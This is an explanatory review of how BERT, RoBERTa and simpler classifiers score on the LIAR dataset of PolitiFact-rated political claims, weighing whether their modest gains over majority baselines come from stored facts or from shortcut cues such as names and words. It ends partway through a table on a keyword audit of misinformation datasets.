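# Shortcut learning in truthfulness classifiers trained on political claims: LIAR and similar benchmarks

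## What is LIAR, and what would count as a shortcut on it?

A truthfulness classifier, also called a veracity classifier or fake-news detector, is a machine-learning model that assigns a truth label to a claim. Developers usually train these models on professional fact-checkers' past verdicts, hoping the models will label new claims as a fact-checker would. The best-known collection of verdicts on political claims is LIAR, a set of 12,836 short statements that Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, gathered from the American fact-checking website PolitiFact. Researchers use it as a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models.

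Many of these models receive only the text of the claim. They cannot look anything up, yet they label more claims correctly than guessing would. One possible explanation is shortcut learning, in which the model learns to use a feature, such as a word or a name, that correlates with the label in this dataset but does not reliably indicate whether claims are true. Judging that explanation requires knowing where the labels come from and what the model receives as input.

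### How PolitiFact rates a statement

PolitiFact started in 2007 and rates statements on a six-step scale called the Truth-O-Meter. The scale was still in use in December 2026, when *No, economic growth data was not purposefully faked* (Jacobson, 2026) gave the lowest rating, Pants on Fire, to a claim by President Donald Trump about government statistics.

Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, described how PolitiFact chose claims during the years that LIAR covers. Staff searched speeches, advertisements, press releases, Facebook posts and interview transcripts for statements that rested on a verifiable fact rather than opinion, and selected those they considered most newsworthy. Among other things, they asked whether a typical person would hear the statement and wonder if it was true. LIAR is therefore not a random sample of political speech, and its share of false statements partly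 reflects what editors found worth checking.

A reporter then researches the claim and proposes a rating, and a panel of editors decides. WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), a guide from a North Carolina broadcaster, describes the panel's process in more detail. Three editors and the reporter discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it allows another reading, whether the speaker supplied evidence, and how PolitiFact handled similar statements before. The editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating. The speaker bears the burden of proof, and the editors base the rating on what people knew when the speaker made the statement. Adair explained that if a statement contains several assertions, the editors look at each one and then rate the whole.

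| PolitiFact's rating | Meaning, in short | Name in LIAR | Binary LIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, nothing significant missing | true | true |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | mostly-true | true |
| Half True | Partly accurate; omits important details or context | half-true | true |
| Mostly False | Some truth in it, but ignores critical facts | barely-true | false |
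| False | Not accurate | false | false |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | pants-fire | false |

LIAR's "barely-true" label is PolitiFact's older name for Mostly False. PolitiFact changed the name in July 2011, but kept the definition, because many readers had complained that the old name put too much weight on the word "true" (Adair, 2011, *A change in the meter*).

The last column of the table shows a grouping made by researchers. Many studies merge the six ratings into two, and *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) does so by splitting the scale in the middle. In this binary version, a half-true claim counts as true, even though by definition it leaves out something important, and a claim one step lower counts as false. Much of the binary task therefore depends on distinguishing two neighbouring ratings, and the editors themselves may have voted two to one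 between them.

### What the dataset contains

Wang downloaded the statements through PolitiFact's programming interface. Most date from 2007 to 2016, and the average length is 17.9 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). The dataset has 10,269 statements for training, 1,284 for validation (choosing a model's settings) and 1,283 for the final test. Five of the six labels have between 2,063 and 2,638 statements each, and pants-fire has 1,050. Republicans account for 5,687 statements and Democrats for 4,150. Another 2,185, many of them social media posts, have no party attached.

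Some of LIAR's labels come from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter, which rates whether a politician has stayed consistent on an issue, not whether a statement is true. Wang converted "full flop" to false, "half flip" to half-true and "no flip" to true. A statement by an official who openly changed position could therefore be labeled false in LIAR even if nothing in it was inaccurate.

Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018), who later published an extended version of the dataset, list the original columns for each statement: an identifier, the label, the statement, its subjects, the speaker, the speaker's job title, home state and party, five counts of the speaker's past ratings, and the context, such as a debate or a television interview. The five counts, called the speaker's credit history, record how often PolitiFact gave that speaker each rating other than "true". They are flawed because they include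 the rating of the statement being judged. The dataset has no column for the date.

To check the quality of the labels, Wang drew 200 statements at random and compared his own judgments with those of PolitiFact's reporters. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Wang worked from PolitiFact's finished reports, which already laid out the evidence and reasoning. The check therefore supports the view that the rulings follow from the reports, but it doesn't measure how often two fact-checkers would reach the same rating if each started with only the claim, which is closer to a classifier's task.

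### One claim, as the journalist and the model receive it

The first example in Wang's paper comes from Donald Trump's June 2015 speech announcing his candidacy. He said, "The last quarter, it was just announced, our gross domestic product was below zero," and then added, "Who ever heard of this? Its never below zero." (The missing apostrophe is in the dataset.) PolitiFact rated the statement Pants on Fire.

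Jacobson (2015), in *Donald Trump gets claim about U.S. GDP doubly wrong*, listed what he had consulted:

- the announcement speech itself;
- a Bureau of Economic Analysis table of quarterly changes in real gross domestic product (GDP), and a second table with its level in dollars;
- the National Bureau of Economic Research's dates for American recessions;
- an economist at George Washington University, whom he interviewed by email.

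He also asked Trump's staff for comment and got no answer. The tables showed that output had indeed shrunk in the first quarter of 2015, at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. They also showed 42 shrinking quarters since 1947, so "never" was far from true. Trump had also confused GDP, which was in the trillions of dollars, with its growth rate. Jacobson added that later revisions might still raise the 2015 figure above zero. That part of the claim could therefore have become false within weeks, while the rating would still refer to the day of the speech.

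A claim-only model has to label the claim from those 23 words alone, without the speaker, the venue or any statistics. "The last quarter" has no fixed meaning without a date, and adding the metadata would not supply one. Some features of the text might correlate with a rating, such as the word "never", the topic of the economy and the indignant question in the middle, but they are not evidence of how often American output has shrunk.

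### How an encoder turns the claim into a label

Most of the models in this literature are encoder models, pretrained language models that convert text into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. The standard examples are BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built at Google, and its successor RoBERTa, by Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*. In pretraining, BERT learns to fill in words that its developers have hidden from running text, 15 percent of the tokens at a time. No truth labels are involved at this stage. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a labelled dataset such as LIAR:

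1. The tokenizer splits the claim into pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary and puts a special classification token in front of them.
2. The layers of the network (12 in the smaller BERT) compute a vector for every token, taking all the other tokens into account. The final vector of the classification token, *C*, stands for the claim as a whole. In the smaller BERT it has 768 numbers.
3. A new classification layer multiplies *C* by a weight matrix *W* with one row per label. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one: *p* = softmax(*CW*ᵀ). The label with the highest probability is the model's answer.
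4. During training, the loss for each claim is −log *p*(correct label), which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The training algorithm adjusts *W* and all the pretrained parameters to reduce it.

For six labels, the new layer has 6 × 768 = 4,608 weights, while the pretrained network has about 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues went through the training data three times in batches of 32 for a standard suite of language tasks. The same settings on LIAR would take fewer than a thousand updates. Liu and colleagues followed the same general procedure with RoBERTa, but they mostly changed the pretraining, which they ran for longer and on much more text.

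In training, PolitiFact's label is the only indication of whether a claim is true. Any feature of the text that raises the probability of the correct label lowers the loss, whether it concerns the economy in 2015 or how often the speaker uses the word "never".

### Accuracy, majority baseline and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the correct label. It means little without a comparison, and the simplest is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. Wang reported a majority baseline of 20.8 percent on the six-way test set.

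The binary baseline is much higher. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* gives label counts for a test set of 1,267 statements, 16 fewer than the original because of a file-loading error. With the labels merged into two classes, 714 statements are true and 553 are false. A program that answers "true" every time therefore scores 56.4 percent.

Macro F1 exposes such a program. It builds on two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the model's "false" answers, for instance, that are correct; recall is the share of the false claims that the model labels "false". F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are. Macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, with a rare label counting as much as a common one. Here is the constant answer next to an invented classifier that gets exactly as many claims right:

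| | Always "true" | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True claims labelled correctly | 714 of 714 | 414 of 714 |
| False claims labelled correctly | 0 of 553 | 300 of 553 |
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| F1 for "true" | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| F1 for "false" | 0 | 0.52 |
| Macro F1 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Wang reported only accuracy, saying that F-measures gave equivalent results on such a balanced dataset. Later papers vary in which metrics they report, and the dataset's Hugging Face page, *LIAR*, lists both accuracy and F1. Macro F1 exposes a model that ignores one of the labels, but not one that uses shortcuts to predict all of them.

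### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the usual reference for the term, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the shapes appear in other places, because it learned location and ignored shape.

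A test set of examples held out from training would normally catch a model that has learned the wrong thing. It fails here because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and share their peculiarities. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort features by how widely they remain useful. The last column below applies their scheme to LIAR with hypothetical examples.

| Feature | Works on training data | Works on held-out test from the same source | Works on changed data | What it might be on LIAR |
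|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | no | no | no | whether the claim contains the letter "e" |
| Overfitting | yes | no | no | a phrase that occurs in a single training claim |
| Shortcut | yes | yes | no | a name that mostly appears in claims with low ratings |
| Intended | yes | yes | yes | whether the growth figure in the claim matches the published one |

Researchers sometimes confuse overfitting with shortcut learning. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, trained several classifiers on LIAR's six labels. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, reached 99.9 percent accuracy on the training claims and 24.9 percent on the test claims. They took this gap as evidence of shortcut learning, citing Geirhos and colleagues for the term. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, the gap shows overfitting, because the model had memorised training examples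 in a way that did not help it with new claims from the same website. A shortcut would also have worked on the test set. If XGBoost used one, its effect is somewhere in the small margin by which test accuracy exceeds the majority baseline, which the gap does not measure.

Encoder models can also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cite an experiment in which BERT had to find the correct line of argument in a set of short texts. In that dataset, the presence of the word "not" was enough to do better than chance, and BERT relied on it despite having been pretrained on large amounts of text.

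The scheme is harder to apply to truthfulness than to the stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues grant that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", but people seldom disagree about it for pictures, where the shape should decide the label and is visible in the image. For a political claim, the intended feature is presumably the match between what the claim asserts and what the facts were at the time. The text supplies only the assertion, so a claim-only model has to get the facts from its own parameters.

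### Three sources of a correct answer

Suppose that a claim-only model labels Trump's statement about GDP correctly. There are three ways in which this could have come about.

The model may have drawn on world knowledge stored in pretraining. BERT's training text includes English Wikipedia, and an article on American recessions would be enough to refute "never". RoBERTa's training text adds 63 million news articles, which Liu and colleagues took from a crawl that ran from September 2016 to February 2019, just after the period that LIAR mainly covers. Some of those articles may discuss claims in the dataset or repeat PolitiFact's verdicts on them. If they repeat the verdicts, the model would have stored the answer to the test question, and that knowledge would not help it with a new claim.

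Encoders plausibly hold usable facts. *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (2020) describes a system that uses BERT as its source of evidence, instead of the usual search through Wikipedia, by having it fill in blanks in sentences. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats judging a claim from a model's internal knowledge alone as a separate task. Its example is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a stable fact that many texts repeat. A growth rate for one quarter is harder to judge this way, as are most of the things politicians argue about.

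The second possible source is a pattern in the dataset. If statements containing "never", or statements about growth under Barack Obama, more often received low ratings in the training set, the model could give this one a low rating without any stored fact about GDP.

The third is luck. A random guess is right one time in six on the full scale and one time in two on the binary version. We cannot rule out luck for a single claim, but it mostly averages out over a whole test set. With 1,283 claims and an accuracy near 60 percent, the remaining 95 percent margin of sampling error is a little under three points either way. A score well above the baseline must therefore come partly from knowledge or regularities.

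Accuracy cannot show whether a model relies on facts or on a shortcut, because it only counts correct answers. Suppose two models classify 100 claims, half of them true. The first has the relevant facts for 24 claims and guesses at random on the other 76, which yields 24 + 38 = 62 correct answers on average. The second has no facts, but it uses a cue that occurs in 60 claims and points to the correct label 70 percent of the time. It guesses on the remaining 40, so it also averages 42 + 20 = 62. The two could have the same macro F1 as well. Only a new set of claims in which the cue is unrelated to the label would distinguish them. The second model would fall to 50, while the first would stay at 62 if it had the facts for as many of the new claims. That condition matters for claims from a later period, where a model that relied on real but outdated knowledge would also lose accuracy.

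The same ambiguity affects published results. *ClaimCheck* (2025) tested several large language models on fact-checking without giving them any evidence. GPT-4o labelled 53.2 percent of the claims correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 52.0 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for a full system with web search. *ClaimCheck* takes the first two figures as evidence that such models encode a fair amount of knowledge relevant to truth. This may well be right, but a model that tends to reject claims that sound like rumours could also score reasonably well if most of the claims were false, and the percentages alone do not rule this out.

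Geirhos and colleagues propose that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain the result, a rule they adapt from a maxim in animal psychology. This seems a sensible default, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who reports that a classifier can recognise falsehood. But to apply the rule to LIAR, someone still has to find words, names or other features in the dataset that predict the label, and show that they predict it well enough to account for the models' scores.

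## How well do BERT and RoBERTa score on LIAR?

Given only the text of a claim, BERT and RoBERTa choose the correct one of PolitiFact's six ratings about 26 to 28 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a baseline that always chooses the most common rating. On the binary version, they usually reach 62 to 65 percent, against a baseline of about 56 percent. Whatever the models learn from LIAR, whether facts or shortcuts, raises their accuracy only five to nine percentage points above these baselines.

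### Scores on the six ratings

Wang published the first LIAR scores in 2017, a year before BERT appeared. A support vector machine (SVM), a classical method that assigns a weight to each feature, labelled 25.5 percent of the test claims correctly. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short word sequences that help predict the label, reached 27.0 percent.

Wang's best result, 27.4 percent, came from a CNN that also received all the metadata, such as the speaker, party and credit history. He described the improvement as significant, but 0.4 points on 1,283 statements amounts to five more correct answers. On the validation set, the same addition lowered accuracy from 26.0 to 24.7 percent. Each metadata field on its own also made the test score worse than text alone. (Later models gained far more from the speaker's credit history, which raises separate problems.)

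Pretrained encoders hardly improved on the CNN. In *To trust a LIAR*, Mifsud, Layfield and colleagues (2021) got 27.7 percent from BERT, 27.3 from RoBERTa-large and 28.2 from ALBERT, a related model. In *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, Whitehouse (2024) trained each model five times and reported averages of 26.4 percent for BERT, 26.7 for RoBERTa and 27.4 for RoBERTa-large. Whitehouse's results first appeared in *Evaluation of Fake News Detection with Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models* (2022).

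The same experiments included models with added knowledge, the best of which was KnowBert, a version of BERT that links names and words in the text to entries in Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet. It averaged 29.0 percent, 2.6 points more than plain BERT. The gain might mean that facts about the world help with some claims. But the links may also help the model match claims that mention the same politician, which would make the politician's name a more effective shortcut.

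Whitehouse cites a much higher figure, 34.5 percent, as the best six-way accuracy without metadata and credits it to Chernyavskiy and Ilvovsky (2020). But they report no such number in *DSNDM*. Their six-way result is a macro F1 of 0.40 to 0.41, for a model that reads the fact-checker's explanation along with the claim. Mifsud and colleagues attribute the 34.5 percent to a BERT model that C. Liu and others published in 2019. That model first decides between true and false and then chooses among the six ratings.

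The second attribution seems more plausible, but *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* omits the figure and gives 29.4 percent as the previous record. Seven points over ordinary BERT would be about 90 test statements, too many to attribute to chance. Either the two-stage design helps or the experiment differed in some other way. Unless someone reproduces the result, 30 percent is a safer estimate of what a claim-only encoder can do.

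### Scores on true and false

*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* has the broadest comparison of encoders without metadata, on a test set nearly identical to the official one. All the models in the table except RoBERTa-large are the smaller size, and several are variations on BERT's design.

| Model | Binary accuracy | Six-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 56.4% | 20.9% |
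| BERT | 65.0% | 28.1% |
| RoBERTa | 64.7% | 26.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 63.5% | not reported |
| ConvBERT | 66.7% | 27.9% |
| DeBERTa | 63.0% | 29.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| LUKE | 65.3% | 28.3% |
| SqueezeBERT | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 61.1% | 20.9% |

XLM-RoBERTa's training run on the six-way task failed. The model's F1 was 7 percent, and a program that always answers "half-true" would get the same accuracy and almost the same F1.

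Binary scores from different papers are often not comparable, because researchers merge the ratings in different ways. Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), in *Verify as You Go*, tested a fact-checking browser extension on a version of LIAR with 9,252 real and 3,555 fake statements. Those counts fit a split that labels only False and Pants on Fire as fake and barely-true claims as real. Always answering "real" on this version would be right 72 percent of the time, better than any encoder in the table above.

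Other studies use three labels. Mamtani and Bhure (2025), in *Pooling Attention*, merged the ratings into fake, partially true and true. They trained a logistic regression on BERT's vectors without fine-tuning BERT, and reached 53.0 percent. They compare this with a majority baseline of 44.3 percent from earlier work, but that baseline looks wrong for their labels. Their paper lists 3,148 statements rated true, whereas Wang found no more than 2,638 for any rating. With the label counts in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, the most common of their three labels would cover only about 37 percent of statements. BERT's lead over always guessing the most common label could therefore be about 9 points or about 16. They also claim a small improvement over Wang's neural network, although his model used six labels.

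### How much of a difference is noise?

The test set is a sample of the claims that PolitiFact might have checked, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different scores. If a model has accuracy *p* on *n* statements, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For an accuracy of 65 percent on 1,267 statements, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,267) = 0.026, or plus or minus 2.6 points, so BERT's binary score is compatible with a true accuracy from 62.4 to 67.6 percent. Every other encoder in the table except XLM-RoBERTa scored within that range. For a six-way score of 27 percent, the margin is 2.4 points.

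Comparing two models on the same statements can be more precise, because both face the same easy and hard claims. The comparison depends only on the *m* statements that exactly one model labels correctly. One model needs a lead of roughly 1.96 × √*m* correct answers for chance to be an unlikely explanation. ConvBERT beat BERT by about 22 answers, which would be convincing if *m* were below about 125, a tenth of the test set. The paper does not report *m*, but it is probably higher, because the models were trained separately and each gets a third of its answers wrong.

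The models' ranking also changes with the task. DeBERTa has the best six-way score and the second-worst binary score. ConvBERT ranks first on the binary task but fifth on the six-way one. If one encoder were clearly better at judging political claims, we would expect it to do well on both.

Several published rankings are too close to trust on this evidence:

- Wang's CNN with metadata led the text-only CNN by five statements.
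- DeBERTa's six-way result beat the previous record of 29.4 percent by about six statements.
- RoBERTa-large did better on the binary task after training on all six ratings than after training on two (64.7 against 63.5 percent), a lead of about 15 statements. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* found the same order on a newer set of PolitiFact claims, which makes this one more believable.

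Training also adds noise, because each run starts from different random values. In Whitehouse's experiments, the standard deviation between runs of the same encoder was 0.6 to 0.9 points. KnowBert's lead over BERT was statistically significant across the five runs, so it is probably not due to training noise. But every run used the same test statements, so averaging the runs doesn't reduce the noise that comes from which statements were in the test set.

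Mifsud and colleagues measured instability more directly by training BERT five times, each time on a different four-fifths of the data, and comparing its ratings of the same test claims. The ratings had an average variance of 0.64, compared with 0.12 for film-review sentiment on a five-step scale. Some of that difference is expected, since LIAR's scale has one more step and predictions vary more on harder tasks. Even so, a claim's predicted rating depends considerably on which other claims were in the training data.

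### Does the model use the text, and does it follow the meaning?

The small margin over the baseline is real. Mifsud and colleagues made a control version of LIAR by randomly reassigning the claims in the training set, so that each label belonged to a different claim. All three encoders fell to between 20 and 21 percent, the level of the majority baseline. The models trained on the original data had therefore learned something from the pairing of claims and labels. The control does not show how much of this was useful facts and how much was shortcuts, because shuffling destroys both.

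Mifsud and colleagues also made a cleaned version of LIAR. They removed 207 entries that were not proper claims, including test data, Spanish text and reports that a politician had changed position, and corrected spelling and grammar by hand. On this version, BERT's accuracy fell from 27.7 to 26.0 percent and ALBERT's from 28.2 to 25.6 percent, while RoBERTa's rose by half a percentage point. They suspected that the flawed entries had been helping the models. That is possible, but the changes are about the size of the sampling error.

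Mifsud and colleagues ran a small test of meaning that is more suggestive. The models correctly rated as true the claim "One out of every four homeless people on our streets is a veteran." They gave the same rating when the ending was changed to "is not a veteran" or to "is a friendly veteran", which should be less common. They even rated the claim true when it ended in "is not homeless", which contradicts the rest of the sentence. This is only one claim, and a model could fail on it and still handle negation elsewhere. But a model that had compared the claim with a stored fact about homeless veterans should have changed its answer.

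### Is RoBERTa better than counting words?

Hasan and colleagues made the most recent argument that encoders help little on LIAR. They tested nine classical algorithms with three kinds of input: counts of the words in a claim (a bag of words), counts that give rarer words more weight, and GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. On the binary task, an SVM with a bag of words reached 62.4 percent. They compared this with 62.0 percent for RoBERTa and concluded that using larger models was not the way to improve scores.

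The two scores come from different experiments. Hasan and colleagues took RoBERTa's score from *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (Khan, Khondaker and colleagues, 2021), which compared 19 models on three datasets. Khan and colleagues did not use LIAR's official split. They tested on a random 20 percent of all the statements, or about 2,560, so the SVM and RoBERTa were tested on largely different claims. With test sets of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.3 points, so RoBERTa could be nearly three points better than the SVM or nearly four points worse.

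The baselines also differ. Two of Khan and colleagues' older neural networks have exactly the precision, recall and F1 that result from giving every claim the same label, and both scored 54 percent, so that must have been the majority baseline on their test set. RoBERTa was therefore about eight points above its baseline, while the SVM was about six points above the official one. Khan and colleagues also describe removing common words and cutting off word endings before giving the texts to the models. If they did so for RoBERTa too, its input was quite unlike the ordinary prose it was pretrained on.

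The encoders in the table above allow a fairer comparison, because they were tested on almost the same statements as the SVM. BERT scores 2.6 points higher than the SVM and RoBERTa 2.3 points higher, which is about 30 more statements classified correctly by each. The SVM's score may be slightly inflated, because it is the best result from nine algorithms, each tried with several inputs. Encoders probably have a small advantage over word counts on LIAR.

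RoBERTa scores much higher on longer texts than on LIAR. In Khan and colleagues' study, it scored 98 percent on one collection of news articles and 96 percent on another. In the second collection, the fake articles came from satirical and hoax sites and the real ones from established news organisations. A model could do well on that collection by recognising how an outlet writes, whereas all of LIAR's labels come from a single fact-checker. High scores for "fake news detection" in general are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models judge short political claims.

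### Why the gap between training and test scores is not the evidence

The drop from training to test accuracy that Hasan and colleagues took as evidence of shortcuts is, as explained earlier, a sign of overfitting. Its size on the six-way task varied widely between their algorithms:

| Algorithm | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Extra Trees | 99.8% | 25.7% |
| Random Forest | 95.2% | 25.7% |
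| SVM | 80.5% | 25.3% |
| AdaBoost | 23.6% | 23.0% |

The first three combine many decision trees, which sort claims by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. With enough questions, such a model can separate nearly every training claim from the rest and memorize its label. It could also memorize randomly assigned labels, and the gap would then be even larger.

A model that relied entirely on a shortcut might have no gap between training and test accuracy. AdaBoost, which fitted the training data poorly, did almost as well on the test set as XGBoost. If its small gain over the baseline came from a politician's name or favourite phrase, its training and test accuracy would be no different. To test for a shortcut, researchers would have to change the suspected feature without changing whether the claim is true, and see whether the model's answer changed. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge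 that they did no such counterfactual testing.

They also describe a "performance ceiling" for models given only text, at a weighted F1 of 0.32 for six labels and 0.64 for two. Weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 scores according to how common each label is, and it is usually close to accuracy or below it. But AdaBoost has a weighted F1 of 0.32 and an accuracy of 0.23. One possible explanation is that the calculation weighted each label by how often the model predicted it. With that mistake, a model that always answered "half-true" would score about 0.35, which is above the six-label ceiling. Their accuracy figures don't have this problem, but they don't establish a ceiling either, because GPT-4 reached 68 percent on the binary task from the same text.

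### What a word-counting model can tell us about an encoder

The SVM scored 62.4 percent, six points above the baseline, using a bag of words. This discards word order, so "Trump attacked Clinton" and "Clinton attacked Trump" have the same representation. The SVM had no pretraining and no information about American politics beyond what it could extract from about 10,000 labelled claims, so its six points must come from associations between words and ratings in those claims. These associations are strong enough to produce most of the margin that BERT and RoBERTa achieve, and we can explain their scores without assuming that the encoders recognise false statements.

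This does not prove that the encoders use the same associations. Two models that each label 62 percent of claims correctly could be right about the same claims, or both could be right on as few as 24 percent of all claims. BERT might miss some claims that the SVM gets right from word counts but label others correctly using facts from Wikipedia. If a claim-by-claim comparison showed that BERT's correct answers were mostly the SVM's plus a few more, word associations would be the likelier explanation.

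Some correct answers may also come from remembering a nearly identical claim. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* examined 50 test claims that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly and GPT-4 had not, and looked up the most similar training claim for each. A few pairs were nearly identical. For example, a test claim about the National Labor Relations Board stopping Boeing from building a factory in a non-union state closely matched a training claim that named South Carolina. Remembering the old verdict helps when a politician repeats a claim, but not when the claim is new. Because the sample was limited to claims that RoBERTa got right and GPT-4 got wrong, it is unclear how common such pairs are in the whole test set.

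## Which words and names in a claim predict its label?

In collections of fact-checked political claims, some names, topics and phrases occur much more often with one label than with the other. These associations gave the word-counting SVM its six-point lead over the baseline on LIAR, but no study appears to have established which words in LIAR account for that lead, or how much BERT and RoBERTa depend on them. The evidence comes mostly from related datasets, plus one small experiment in which researchers swapped politicians' names.

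### Names and topics

Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, looked for such phrases in MultiFC, a collection of claims from 38 fact-checking organisations. They took 7,861 claims from 2007 to 2015, nearly the same years as LIAR, and left out ratings between mostly true and mostly false. They then ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information:

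LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log(*p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*)).

Here *p*(*w*, *l*) is how often phrase *w* occurs together with label *l*, as a share of all phrase occurrences. The fraction compares the label's share among claims containing the phrase with its share overall. A phrase therefore ranks high if it is both common and lopsided. These are some of the top phrases, in a dataset where 52 percent of claims are false:

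| Leaning false | Share false | Leaning true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| scott walker | 81% | no. 1 | 86% |
| care law | 80% | rhode island | 75% |
| says president | 78% | john mccain | 73% |
| barack obama | 69% | voted against | 71% |
| social security | 68% | mitt romney | 69% |

The phrases "barack obama" and "care law" probably predict labels because of how claims are selected. A claim that names Obama usually comes from someone else, often an opponent, and fact-checkers pick claims that sound doubtful. Politicians also repeat talking points, so one false statement about the health care law can enter a dataset in several versions, and "care law" then predicts a false label. Neither phrase is a reason to reject a new claim, since 31 percent of the occurrences of "barack obama" were in true claims.

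Each of the 38 fact-checking organisations in MultiFC has its own subjects and rating habits, so a phrase may partly identify the organisation. LIAR has only one fact-checker, so its associations between phrases and labels could be weaker. When Wang gave a neural network LIAR's subject column along with the text, accuracy on the six ratings was 23.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for text alone. Topic could still be a cue, because the text usually reveals it.

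### Numbers, hedges and strong words

False statements might also differ from true ones in style. A speaker who has looked something up can give a figure, while one who hasn't may exaggerate or stay vague. *Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017), the usual evidence for this, compared articles from satirical, hoax and propaganda sites with articles from established news agencies and newspapers. The unreliable articles used numbers 0.43 times as often as the news articles, strongly subjective words 1.51 times as often, hedges 1.19 times and superlatives 1.17 times. But these ratios describe whole articles in different genres. A satirical column would contain fewer figures than a wire report even if every sentence in it were accurate.

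In a separate test on PolitiFact statements, Rashkin and colleagues used 4,366 direct quotes. They kept each speaker's quotes in the same part of the data, so a model could not improve its test score by learning a speaker's favourite phrases in training. An LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, reached a macro F1 of 0.56 on two labels. Always choosing the majority label gives 0.39, but guessing at random in proportion to the labels gives about 0.50, which is only about 0.06 below the LSTM.

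Rashkin and colleagues then added counts from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as negations, numbers and swearing. On the validation quotes, this raised the macro F1 of naive Bayes, a simple word-counting classifier, from 0.44 to 0.58. The LSTM's score on the test quotes fell slightly, to 0.52. They suggest that the LSTM had already learned some of this information from the text. Style therefore seems to help predict PolitiFact's ratings, though the experiment doesn't show which categories help.

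Absolute words are harder to classify as shortcuts or legitimate cues. Two of the three sample claims in Wang's paper received low ratings because of a single word. Trump used "never" in a claim about GDP, and Nancy Pelosi promised that "everybody" would pay less and get better care because of the new health care law. PolitiFact rated Pelosi's claim False because some people would pay more. One counterexample refutes a claim about everybody, so such claims are easier to get wrong. Lowering the rating slightly when a claim contains "everybody" might therefore work on other datasets too, which would make the word a weak but legitimate cue, though the rule would still fail on every true claim that contains it.

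One encoder did not seem to use intensifying adverbs such as "absolutely" as a cue. In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, Flores and Hao (2022) fine-tuned BERT on binary LIAR and found that removing these adverbs from false statements never changed the predicted label.

### PolitiFact's own headlines and repeated claims

Some entries in LIAR are headings, such as "On redistricting" or "On banning earmarks", rather than claims. They probably come from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter, whose "full flop" verdicts LIAR counts as false. PolitiFact is most likely to examine a politician's consistency when it suspects a change of position, so "On" followed by a topic at the start of an entry could predict the label "false".

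The effect on scores must be small. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* lists 69 test entries that GPT-4 declined to rate, and about two dozen have this form. If a model labelled all of those correctly, instead of the 56 percent expected from always answering "true", its accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point. Nobody seems to have published the label counts for these entries, though anyone with the dataset could count them in minutes.

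Exact repeats are rarer still. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) removed only 26 of the 10,269 training statements for being duplicates or also appearing in the validation or test set. Paraphrases, like the two claims about Boeing's factory, are harder to count. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* tested their value indirectly by giving GPT-4 the most similar training claim and its rating along with each test claim. Accuracy rose from 64.9 to 66.6 percent with one wording of the prompt and fell to 63.5 percent with another. For most test claims, the most similar training claim does not seem to reveal much about the label, at least to GPT-4.

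### A keyword audit of LIAR and other datasets

Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, checked whole datasets for predictive words. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They removed stop words such as "the" and found the 40 most frequent remaining words in each dataset.
2. They trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict the label from those words alone. Each tree could ask up to 20 questions in a row.
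3. They computed macro F1, first for true and false claims only and then with mixed claims as a third label.
4. They compared the result with random guessing in proportion to the label frequencies. A score far above guessing counts as a failure, because 40 words should not reveal whether claims are true.

| Dataset | Macro F1 from 40 words | Guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | 82.2 | 50.0 | fails |
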